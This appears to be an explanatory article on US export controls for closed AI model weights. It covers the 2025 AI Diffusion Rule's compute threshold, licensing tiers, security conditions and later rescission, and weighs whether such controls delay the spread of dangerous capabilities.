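# Export controls on closed AI model weights as a way to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities during a race

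## Model weights, export law and how AI capabilities spread

Export controls are rules that require government permission to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. They mostly cover things with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, aircraft parts and computer chips. In January 2025 the United States extended its controls to the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer does not release them. The government never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026. In June 2026 it used a different export-control power to cut foreign access to two models made by the American company Anthropic for 18 days.

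These controls aim to slow proliferation, the spread to more actors of a capability that could be misused. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule cites the danger that models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks, or serve foreign armies and surveillance agencies. A control that only delays the spread can still be worthwhile if it leaves time to understand a new model and prepare defenses. It is disputed whether controls on weights cause much delay while companies and states race each other.

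### Weights and hosted access

An AI model is a program that runs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. Its designers first choose the operations and their arrangement, called the architecture, and write them as code. Before training, the program's output is close to meaningless. In training, the developer feeds it large amounts of data while an algorithm scores the outputs and repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that make some operations count for more than others. BIS regarded the weights as the valuable part because the architecture is often public, and engineers can often reconstruct it when it is not.

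Weights are expensive to produce because training a leading model takes a large cluster of advanced chips. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, studied models with public weights. The study's *Background* chapter cites an estimate that training costs for leading models were doubling about every ten months.

Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. BIS warned that anyone who steals the weights can copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. Thieves would still need the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, but running it takes far less computing power than training it did.

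Most people who use AI never have a copy of the model's weights. They use hosted access, which means they send a prompt through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API, a connection for other software), and the developer's computers return an answer. A closed-weight model is available only through hosted access, from the developer or a partner. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Developers can also choose an option in between, such as giving the weights to a few vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages.

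Someone who holds the weights can change the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. NTIA notes that fine-tuning takes much less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. Developers use it to adapt models to a language or culture that the original training data neglected. It can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and whoever removes them can share the altered copy. The original developer cannot take the weights back or see what the holder does with them. But very large models tend to run in commercial data centers, where a legal demand to take them down is more likely to work.

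A developer that offers only hosted access can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, but its safeguards do not catch everything. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute of models from four leading American developers. The testers asked plain questions, without using known tricks for getting around safeguards. Every model gave them information that would probably fall under US arms-export rules in at least one category of weaponry or defense equipment. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was right, so the result is a proof of concept. Hosted access can therefore spread dangerous capabilities too, but a developer that notices this can stop it, which it could not do if it had lost control of the weights.

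### How a capability reaches new actors

There are five main routes: licensed transfer, theft, open release, distillation and independent development.

In a licensed transfer, a developer sends weights abroad with the government's permission. BIS accepted that American companies may need to store models in foreign data centers to serve customers there well. But each extra copy could be stolen, and BIS judged that some risk remains even when the recipient has passed its vetting and the country is an ally with strong export controls.

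Theft takes only one successful intrusion or one disloyal employee, and stolen weights can quickly become public, as when a Meta language model leaked onto the internet in 2023. In an open release, the developer deliberately makes the model available to everyone. The French company Mistral AI published Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server, so no single party could withdraw it.

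Distillation does not require a copy of the weights. Someone sends a hosted model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers, which gives it some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. In independent development, a rival trains a comparable model with its own chips, data and staff.

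A license requirement for weights acts directly on licensed transfer. It can also make theft harder if the government attaches security conditions to the licenses. It does little about the other routes, so the delay it can cause is limited, because a rival can get a capability by whichever route is quickest. Suppose a rival state could steal a model's weights within six months or train an equivalent within ten. Perfect protection against theft would then delay the state by four months. If it could also download an open-weight equivalent after five months, the protection would cause no delay.

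Racing shortens several of these times. A company afraid of falling behind spends more on training, which brings independent development forward. It also sells access early and widely, and someone could use any new account to collect answers for distillation. The company is also more tempted to postpone security measures that slow its engineers down. A state has more reason to steal a rival's weights as the rival's lead grows, because the weights become more valuable to it.

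Whether a race encourages a developer to release its model weights openly depends on whether it is ahead or behind. The leader has good reason to keep its weights closed, since they are what it sells. A company or country that is behind can gain users and outside developers by giving its model away. In autumn 2024, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) described China's AI industry as betting heavily on open models, partly to build efficient systems that did not depend on the chips the US government had barred.

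### How US export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the president to regulate exports and directs the Commerce Department to carry out most of that regulation, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Commerce does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It keeps a list of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, and can require a license for anything on it. It also investigates violations and enforces the rules.

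In an example from Just Security, an engineer at an American company emails technical drawings to a factory abroad. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include any transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner, so emailing the drawings is an export, just as shipping them would be. The exporter is the engineer or the employer.

The company first determines whether the drawings are subject to the EAR. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a company has no obligations if neither its item nor its activity is subject to the regulations. If the drawings are subject to the EAR, the company looks for them on the control list, which gives each entry a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, for instance, and the 2025 rule created 4E091 for closed model weights. The entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use determine whether the company needs a license. If it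 needs one, it applies to BIS or relies on a license exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet certain conditions. The company might be free to send the drawings to a Canadian in Canada without a license but barred from sending them to a Russian in Russia.

The engineer can also export the drawings by sharing them with a foreign colleague in the same American office. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States (roughly, someone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident) is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This matters a good deal to AI companies because they employ many foreign engineers.

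What counts as a release is less settled. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving someone the weights themselves is probably a release. The central legal question about the June 2026 order became whether answering a prompt from a user of a hosted model is a release.

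That order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, in confidence and without public rulemaking, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. If the engineer's employer had received one about the foreign factory, it would have needed a license from then on, even for drawings that the control list didn't cover. BIS can use these letters to act quickly and narrowly, but they give other companies little idea of what the government will object to next.

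US jurisdiction can also follow technology abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made in a foreign plant is subject to the EAR if the item, the plant or a major component of the plant is the direct product of specified technology or software. If the drawings were specified technology, the foreign factory could need a US license to ship equipment built from them to a third country. The rule is especially important for chips because many of the most advanced ones come from foreign plants that use American tools.

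Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. Under the 2025 rule, a developer would therefore have needed a license to send a closed model's weights to a single foreign company, but not to publish them for the whole world.

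The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for files ready to load into a machine that makes firearms. Regulators have therefore controlled published files before, in narrow cases.

### Chips before weights

Until 2025 the United States applied export controls to AI almost entirely through chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, arguing that China's military and intelligence services would use AI in weapons, planning and surveillance. It extended the controls to more countries in 2023, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. BIS is still expanding the chip rules, and in November 2026 it issued one on the remote use of advanced chips in third-country data centers (BIS, 2026).

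BIS's announcement of that rule refers to "super intelligence (SI)" chips where earlier documents used "AI". The change comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Developers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human minds, but in US export rules the new term covers the same technology as the old one. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still write "AI".

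Controls on the models themselves were under discussion well before 2025. In October 2023, President Biden asked for advice on models with public weights, and NTIA delivered it on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concentrates on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technologies. The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open release for the time being, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting access later. The agency also wanted the government to track the lag between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in an open one.

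NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence of a danger might emerge only after developers had built or released a model that posed it. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so monitoring gives useful warning only if closed models reach a dangerous capability first and someone tests them for it before an open model catches up.

CEPA reported that by autumn 2024 US officials were preparing export controls on AI models but had not said publicly whether the controls would cover open models. BIS's January 2025 rule required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models and did not restrict open weights.

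## What the January 2025 rule controlled and how it ended

### Which models counted

The rule identified the most advanced models by how much computation their training used. Its new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed AI models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as single additions or multiplications.

BIS used computation as a stand-in for ability. It cited research showing that models with the same architecture improve as developers use more operations to train them. Computation is also convenient for regulators because developers set a "compute budget" before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. BIS said it would consider other measures if better ones appeared.

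BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations for two reasons. Developers had already stored models trained with fewer operations all over the world, and foreign companies offered such models too, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations or more, to make it significantly easier to do things that threaten national security.

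BIS attached technical notes on how to count operations. In a simple layer with N weights, each piece of training data takes 6N operations, two per weight to produce an output and four per weight to work out how the weights should change. Training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion pieces of data, which in a language model are words or parts of words. The count includes fine-tuning but excludes collecting and selecting the data.

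BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay under the threshold by having a large model write the training data for a small one. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. A small model trained mostly on the answers of a controlled closed model would therefore have crossed the threshold too. The rule formally covered distillation, but only when the new model's weights were under US jurisdiction and its developer kept them closed.

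The entry did not cover open weights, however much training had gone into them. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold in January 2025. It judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had efficient training methods they did not share. It also thought the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. For example, independent researchers use them to study safety and build defenses, and small companies have built many of the leading translation tools on them.

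Under the BIS rule, someone who trained an open model further and kept the result private could export the weights without a license if the extra training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation has 2.5 × 10^25.) Suppose a bank starts from the best open model, which took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. If the bank adds 2 × 10^25, the total passes 10^26, but the bank can still export the weights without a license. If it adds 4 × 10^25, it needs a license.

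BIS also exempted closed models that were behind the best open one, since nobody would go to the trouble of stealing weights when better ones were free to download. To apply the exemption, an exporter had to take the most capable open-weight model, as judged by a range of common benchmarks. It then needed an estimate of how many operations it would take to match that model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. If C is the number of operations used to train a closed model and T is this estimate, the weights needed a license when

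C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ T.

An exporter could classify its own model by relying on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. It could also ask BIS for a ruling.

Because of this exemption, the control on a closed model would have lasted about as long as open developers took to catch up with it. Once anyone published a much stronger model, T would rise and the control on older closed models would lapse. Publication anywhere in the world counted, including by a Chinese company. BIS accepted this. It expected foreign developers to keep releasing more powerful models and considered controls on anything behind the frontier pointless.

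### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied to every country, including close allies. BIS then removed most of the burden for companies from friendly places through a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The eligible places were the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose the 18 because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted and because it expected their companies to put AI to good use.

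Eligibility depended mainly on where the recipient and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters. The regulation's text, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let a company from a listed place receive weights at a facility almost anywhere. The facility had to meet security conditions and could not be in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's group D:5), such as China. A company from an unlisted country could not use the exception even for a data center in London.

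An exporter needed a license to send weights to such a company, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise. BIS justified this by the damage that a single diversion could do. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might be able to use all of the model's abilities permanently.

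BIS exempted deemed exports from the license requirement when the foreign person was a permanent regular employee of a company based in the United States or a listed place. For example, an Indian engineer on an American developer's staff could keep working with weights that the developer would need a license to send to an Indian company.

The rule controlled where model weights were physically stored. BIS placed no new limits on hosted access, so a foreign customer that could not receive a copy of a model could still use it. BIS presented this approach as a way to keep the benefits of advanced models available worldwide.

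### Models trained abroad or on rented computers

Some foreign developers would have needed American permission to move weights that had never been in the United States. BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule that covered the weights of a closed model above the threshold if a developer abroad trained it on chips subject to US export rules.

Suppose a company in the United Arab Emirates trained such a model in Abu Dhabi on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. US export law already covers such chips, and the new rule would have extended it to the weights. The company would have needed a US license to send them to a partner in Egypt, and BIS would have presumed denial. Fine-tuning the model on other equipment or compressing it would not have removed the license requirement.

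The rule would not have covered a developer that trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction. BIS did not expect this gap to be large. It believed that nobody could train a model using more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found many foreign developers using chips made with US technology.

A foreign company can also rent computing power inside the United States. Training a model there is not an export, but the company's American subsidiary could send the finished weights to its parent within hours. To address this, BIS added a "red flag", a warning sign that a transaction may lead to a violation, to its guidance for exporters. The red flag applied when a cloud provider helped train a model above the threshold for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed places. The provider was then supposed to ask whether the customer planned to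 export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding a violation. But BIS did not forbid the service, and the safeguard relied heavily on the customer answering honestly.

### Security conditions for copies abroad

A developer that used the exception had to store the weights in a facility that met detailed security conditions, which AGORA reproduces. The building and its systems had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard that US agencies apply to their most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The core server areas could not have windows, and the operator needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

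The weights had to be kept on machines that no other organization used. The operator had to work out the outgoing data rate needed by each connection that could give access to the weights, and limit the connection to that rate. If that limit would still let someone extract the weights within six months, the connection could offer only narrow functions, such as answering prompts or fine-tuning.

Copying a two-terabyte model over six months means sending about 127 kilobytes, or roughly 21,000 English words, every second. A large hosted service can easily send out more text than that, so its operator would have had to use the narrower kind of connection.

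The operator also had to vet everyone with unescorted access to the building and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from such a country needed extra checks. The operator had to run a program to detect threats from its own employees.

BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet these conditions, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. For those eight months, developers could have used the exception to send weights abroad before the protections were in place.

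The conditions would probably have made theft from foreign data centers harder. But they gave developers no reason to protect the original weights better, because a developer that kept its weights at home did not need the exception. A thief could have targeted the least protected copy. The conditions also expressly exempted intentional publication.

### Controls on chips

Most of the rule concerned chips. BIS wanted the controls on chips and weights to work together, because an adversary that could not get the weights of an advanced model would have to train its own, which would take thousands of advanced chips. The rule therefore required a license to send the most advanced chips to any country, whereas earlier rules had focused on China and other countries of concern.

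The rule measured chip quantities in total processing performance (TPP), a rating that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Recipient's headquarters | Closed weights above the threshold | Most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States and the 18 listed places | Exception, if the storage site is secure and outside embargoed countries and Macau | Exception for sites in the listed places, after the buyer certifies how it will use the chips |
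| Most other countries | License with a presumption of denial | License with a presumption of approval up to a national allocation, then denial |
| China, other embargoed countries and Macau | License with a presumption of denial | License with a presumption of denial, as before |

The national allocation was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s per country. A government could double its allocation by giving the United States suitable security assurances. A single buyer outside China, the other embargoed countries and Macau could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

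Companies that wanted to build larger data centers could apply to BIS for advance approval as validated end users. A company from a listed place could get a single approval covering most of the world. It could put at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the listed places, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips for validated companies did not count against a country's allocation.

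Companies from most other countries could also seek validated status, but they needed separate approval for each country where they wanted to operate. Each company's limit per country was scheduled to rise from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) at the start of 2025 to about 5.1 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

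So the chip controls had a stated target of about a year's delay, at least for this group of companies. BIS set no such target for the weights. Validated companies also needed BIS's permission to train models above the threshold outside the listed places, or for companies from outside those places. They could still sell access to finished models and rent out computing power for running them.

### An example

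Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and no open-weight model comes close to it. The developer wants to put one copy in its own data center in Britain, another in an Indian company's data center in India and a third in a Chinese company's data center in China. The model is above the threshold and none of the exemptions applies, so under the rule each transfer needs a license or a license exception.

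The developer can use the exception for the British copy because it is an American company and the data center is outside the embargoed countries. It does not have to apply to BIS, but it does have to make sure that the site meets the security conditions. The same would be true if the developer owned a data center in India.

The developer does need a license to send the weights to the Indian company's data center, because the company has its headquarters in an unlisted country, and BIS will presume denial. To have a chance of approval, the developer would need to show that the company had adequate security and posed no risk of passing the weights on. It would be much easier to offer the company hosted access, or to run the model for it in an American-owned data center in India, neither of which requires a license application.

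The Chinese company also faced a license requirement and a presumption of denial. On paper, the rule treated Indian and Chinese recipients of weights alike, though an application for China would also have had to get past older restrictions on military users and uses. But if the developer wanted to own the data center itself, it could do so in India under the exception, while in China it would still need a license.

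If another company published an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, 4E091 would no longer cover the developer's model, even though that model hadn't changed. The developer could then send it to all three places without a license under that entry.

### Problems with the threshold

BIS's case for measuring computation depended on the architecture staying the same, but developers keep improving their designs and training methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. In other words, each year a developer needs only about a sixth as many operations to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, abilities that took 10^26 operations at the start would take

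10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year, and

10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 operations after two.

Two years after the rule, a developer could match the kind of model that had worried BIS while using less than 3 percent of the operations that triggered the license requirement.

BIS wanted to control the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, rather than a fixed level of ability. It expected developers to use several times more computation every year. If they had, each new leading model would have been well above 10^26, and it would have mattered less that older abilities could be reached with less computation.

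Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. Judged by their own training alone, these models fell below the rule's threshold and would not have needed a license even if BIS had enforced it.

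The rule's method of counting training computation might have caught some of these models. If a model had learned from enough unpublished text written by a larger closed model, the computation used to train the larger model would have counted toward the smaller model's total. Whether a model needed a license could then have depended on where its training data came from, which outsiders can rarely see. Outsiders also have trouble estimating the computation used to train a single model. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. BIS would therefore have had to rely heavily on what developers told it.

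The exemption for closed models behind the best open one had a related flaw. BIS justified it by comparing the models' capabilities, but the test in the regulation compared training operations. Suppose that matching the best open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations with published methods. A closed developer whose secret methods are four times as efficient trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, equivalent to 8 × 10^26 with published methods. The closed model is better than the open one, yet it is exempt because it took fewer than 3 × 10^26 operations. BIS knew that closed developers had such methods, since it cited them as one reason closed models were ahead.

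Better published methods would not have corrected this, because BIS specified that the estimate should not fall as algorithms improved. Exporters could therefore be certain that a model exempt one year would not need a license the next just because someone had found a way to train a comparable open model with less compute. But it also meant the cut-off could rise above 10^26 and never drop below it.

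BIS could have amended the rule to lower the threshold every year. To keep up with a sixfold annual gain, the threshold would have had to fall to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by January 2027. A threshold that low would have covered many weaker models trained with older methods, as well as models with close foreign substitutes, which BIS had wanted to leave uncontrolled. Testing each model's capabilities would identify dangerous models more accurately, but the developer would learn whether it needed a license only after paying for the training.

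### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day, but the export rule survived because BIS had issued it under the Export Control Reform Act. Some commentators have wrongly written that Trump repealed the rule as soon as he took office, and they may have confused it with the order.

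The Commerce Department announced in the week of the May deadline that it would rescind the rule. GAO dates the press release to 12 May, while the law firm Pillsbury gives 13 May. The department told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that BIS also said it would publish a formal notice of rescission and later issue a replacement. Companies and allied governments had been protesting the rule's effects.

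The formal notice did not appear for another 18 months. Until then, 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and companies had to decide whether to comply with a rule the government had promised not to enforce.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and lets Congress overturn them. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it.

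Pillsbury explains that the plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule did not yet count, because Commerce still had to complete the formal steps. The instruction not to enforce the rule did count, because it applied to every company from then on and in effect suspended the licensing and reporting requirements. Commerce had somewhat weakened its own argument by saying that the announcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to describe the instruction as an internal matter.

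Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised exporters of chips and covered weights to keep checking their transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. If the developer in the example had sent its model to the Indian company in June 2025, it could in theory face a penalty as late as June 2030, though it could argue that it relied on the government's announcement. BIS did not start enforcing the rule after GAO's decision.

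Leaving the rule in place also caused confusion about older chip controls, because the rule had rewritten parts of them. On 31 May 2026, BIS had to clarify that a 2023 license requirement still applied to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), a law firm's note on the guidance, attributes the ambiguity to the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule.

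BIS formally rescinded the January 2025 rule as part of a longer rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule mainly limits the supply of computing power to Chinese companies through data centers abroad. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that the rule removed 4E091 from the control list and also removed several of the license exceptions. The foreign direct product rule for weights and the warning to cloud providers both depended on 4E091, so they no longer apply to anything.

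BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It removed the worldwide license requirement for those chips, restored the earlier requirements for particular groups of countries, and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American companies operating in those five. It did not replace the control on weights. The agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

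## The case that controlling closed weights buys time

BIS never enforced the control on weights, so nobody can measure how much time it would have bought. Its supporters based their case on what someone can do with a copy of the weights and on how AI companies compete. Two of them, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND and Janet Egan of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), set out their views in the podcast *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Kevin Frazier recorded it two days after BIS announced the rule.

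### The dangers they had in mind

To support its warnings about weapons and cyberattacks, BIS cited two 2024 government assessments, one from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and one from the Department of Homeland Security. The department concluded that AI might make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop for states and other groups. BIS also said that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply procedures and help troubleshoot failed steps, so that people without expertise could design and produce a weapon cheaply.

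Anthropic, which wrote to BIS in April 2025 that it "strongly supports" the rule, had some test results to add to these forecasts about future models. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, gave better advice than earlier models on key steps toward a biological weapon and made fewer mistakes in critical tasks. The model still made several critical errors, so Anthropic judged that it could provide only limited help. The company expected these abilities to grow over the next two to four years.

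Anthropic was already selling hosted access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote this. Controlling weights addresses only the extra danger from someone who has a copy and can remove the safeguards, so the case for it depends on the safeguards on hosted access preventing a good deal of misuse.

### The argument from delay

A single copy of a model's weights is valuable because it contains the whole result of an expensive training run. In a report on protecting weights, RAND describes them as encoding a model's core capabilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework* calls their theft a potential "compute shortcut", because a rival without enough chips to train a model could steal a finished one.

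Anyone who stole a model would still need chips to run it. Heim told Frazier that computing power limits the use of models as well as their training. He mentioned a set of puzzles on which the highest score had taken more than $20,000 of computing power for a single task. A state short of chips might therefore steal a model and be unable to use it on anything like its owner's scale. But a small group wanting help with one weapon would need far less computing power.

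A mistake with weights is also permanent. The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in places without controls. BIS thought the risk was greater for weights. Inspectors who miss one shipment of smuggled chips can still limit the damage by catching later ones, but a weights smuggler only has to succeed once.

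A government has reason to be cautious about approving transfers of a model's weights even if it is unsure how dangerous the model is. BIS can later approve a transfer it first refused, but it cannot get a copy back if the model turns out to be dangerous. Waiting makes sense as long as it does little harm, and supporters thought this was the case because the rule did not restrict hosted access. Heim pointed out that people all over the world could still use the models.

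Competition pushes developers to be less cautious. Anthropic predicted that, without controls, economic factors would drive frontier AI data centers offshore. It expected some governments to offer hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to American companies that built on their territory. This prediction was about computing infrastructure, but the point also applies to weights, because a data center needs a copy of a model's weights to run it.

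Two developers might compete to host their models in a Gulf state, where the customer would sign with whichever could launch first. Good security would delay a launch by three months. A developer that took the precautions alone would lose the contract, so both would skip them, even if each would prefer that both took them. A license condition requiring both to take the precautions would remove the advantage of skipping them.

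That only works if the condition applies to every serious competitor. BIS tried to cover foreign developers through the chips they trained on, but Gibson Dunn argued that BIS's claims over foreign-made products had grown faster than its ability to enforce them. The firm thought it unclear whether foreign developers would learn of the new claim, or submit to US licensing if they did.

The competitive pressure may also have been weaker than the example suggests. According to Heim, the big cloud providers already met most of the security requirements, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said the company could comply fully. Smaller companies would have found compliance harder. If Heim was right, the largest companies could have complied easily, but the rule would have barely changed how they stored weights.

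The final step in the argument is that a delay of months is worth having. In January 2025, a senior White House official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, "and so every minute counts" (Defense One, 2025).

Supporters wanted the time for different purposes. Anthropic wanted to preserve the American lead because it thought the first country to develop powerful AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discusses export controls in connection with a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development.

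Extra time helps prevent misuse because defenders can use it to prepare. A software company, for instance, can use a new model to find flaws in its products and fix them before attackers get an equally good model. Suppose defenders need six months to prepare after a developer finishes a model. If outsiders get the same capability immediately, people are exposed for six months. Delaying outsiders by four months cuts the exposure to two months, and delaying them by six or more eliminates it. But if defenders do nothing with the extra time, the delay only postpones the harm.

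### An illustration of the earliest route

How far a control can move T depends on the quickest of the five routes by which capabilities spread:

T = the earliest of the dates for transfer, theft, open release, distillation and independent development.

A control delays only the routes it affects. In a hypothetical timeline, a transfer is possible at month 0, distillation at month 4, open release at month 6, theft at month 12 and independent development at month 18.

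| What the government stops | Earliest route left | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Transfer, month 0 | None |
| Transfer | Distillation, month 4 | 4 months |
| Transfer and theft | Distillation, month 4 | 4 months |
| Distillation | Transfer, month 0 | None |
| Transfer and distillation | Open release, month 6 | 6 months |
| Transfer, distillation and open release | Theft, month 12 | 12 months |

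Barring transfers delays the outsider by only four months. Preventing theft as well adds nothing, because the outsider would have distilled the model long before stealing it. Preventing distillation adds two months if transfers are also barred, but achieves nothing by itself. When critics object that barring transfers leaves other routes open, supporters can therefore reply that measures against those routes achieve little while anyone can buy a copy.

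How long barring transfers would delay an outsider depends on the outsider. A terrorist group might be unable to distill or train a model, so barring transfers would hold it back until the open release at month 6. A state with excellent hackers might steal the weights in month 1, so barring transfers would delay it by only a month.

Controls on weights do not stop distillation, which may well limit how much time they buy against China. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate that Chinese laboratories, large and small, were using distillation to stay close behind American ones and make up for their shortage of computing power (Chhabra, 2025).

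The White House official's estimate also implies that barring sales could not have delayed Chinese developers by more than six to 18 months, because they were already reaching the level of American models in that time without buying the weights.

Uncertainty about the dates lowers the average gain. Suppose distillation is equally likely to take two months or six, and open release three months or nine, so the averages are still four and six. If the two are independent, the four equally likely outcomes have the outsider waiting two, two, three or six months. The average wait is 3.25 months, less than the four in the table, because either route might be quick. But there is a one-in-four chance that both are slow, in which case barring transfers gains six months.

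The calculation also treats outsiders as either having a capability or lacking it. In practice, a distilled copy may be weaker than the original, in which case barring transfers would keep the original's remaining advantage out of reach for longer than four months.

### What the rule would have changed

The weak point in the example is its assumption that a developer would transfer its weights at month 0, because closed developers rarely hand their weights to rivals. If nobody was going to transfer them, the outsider waits until month 4 with or without a license requirement, and the control adds no delay.

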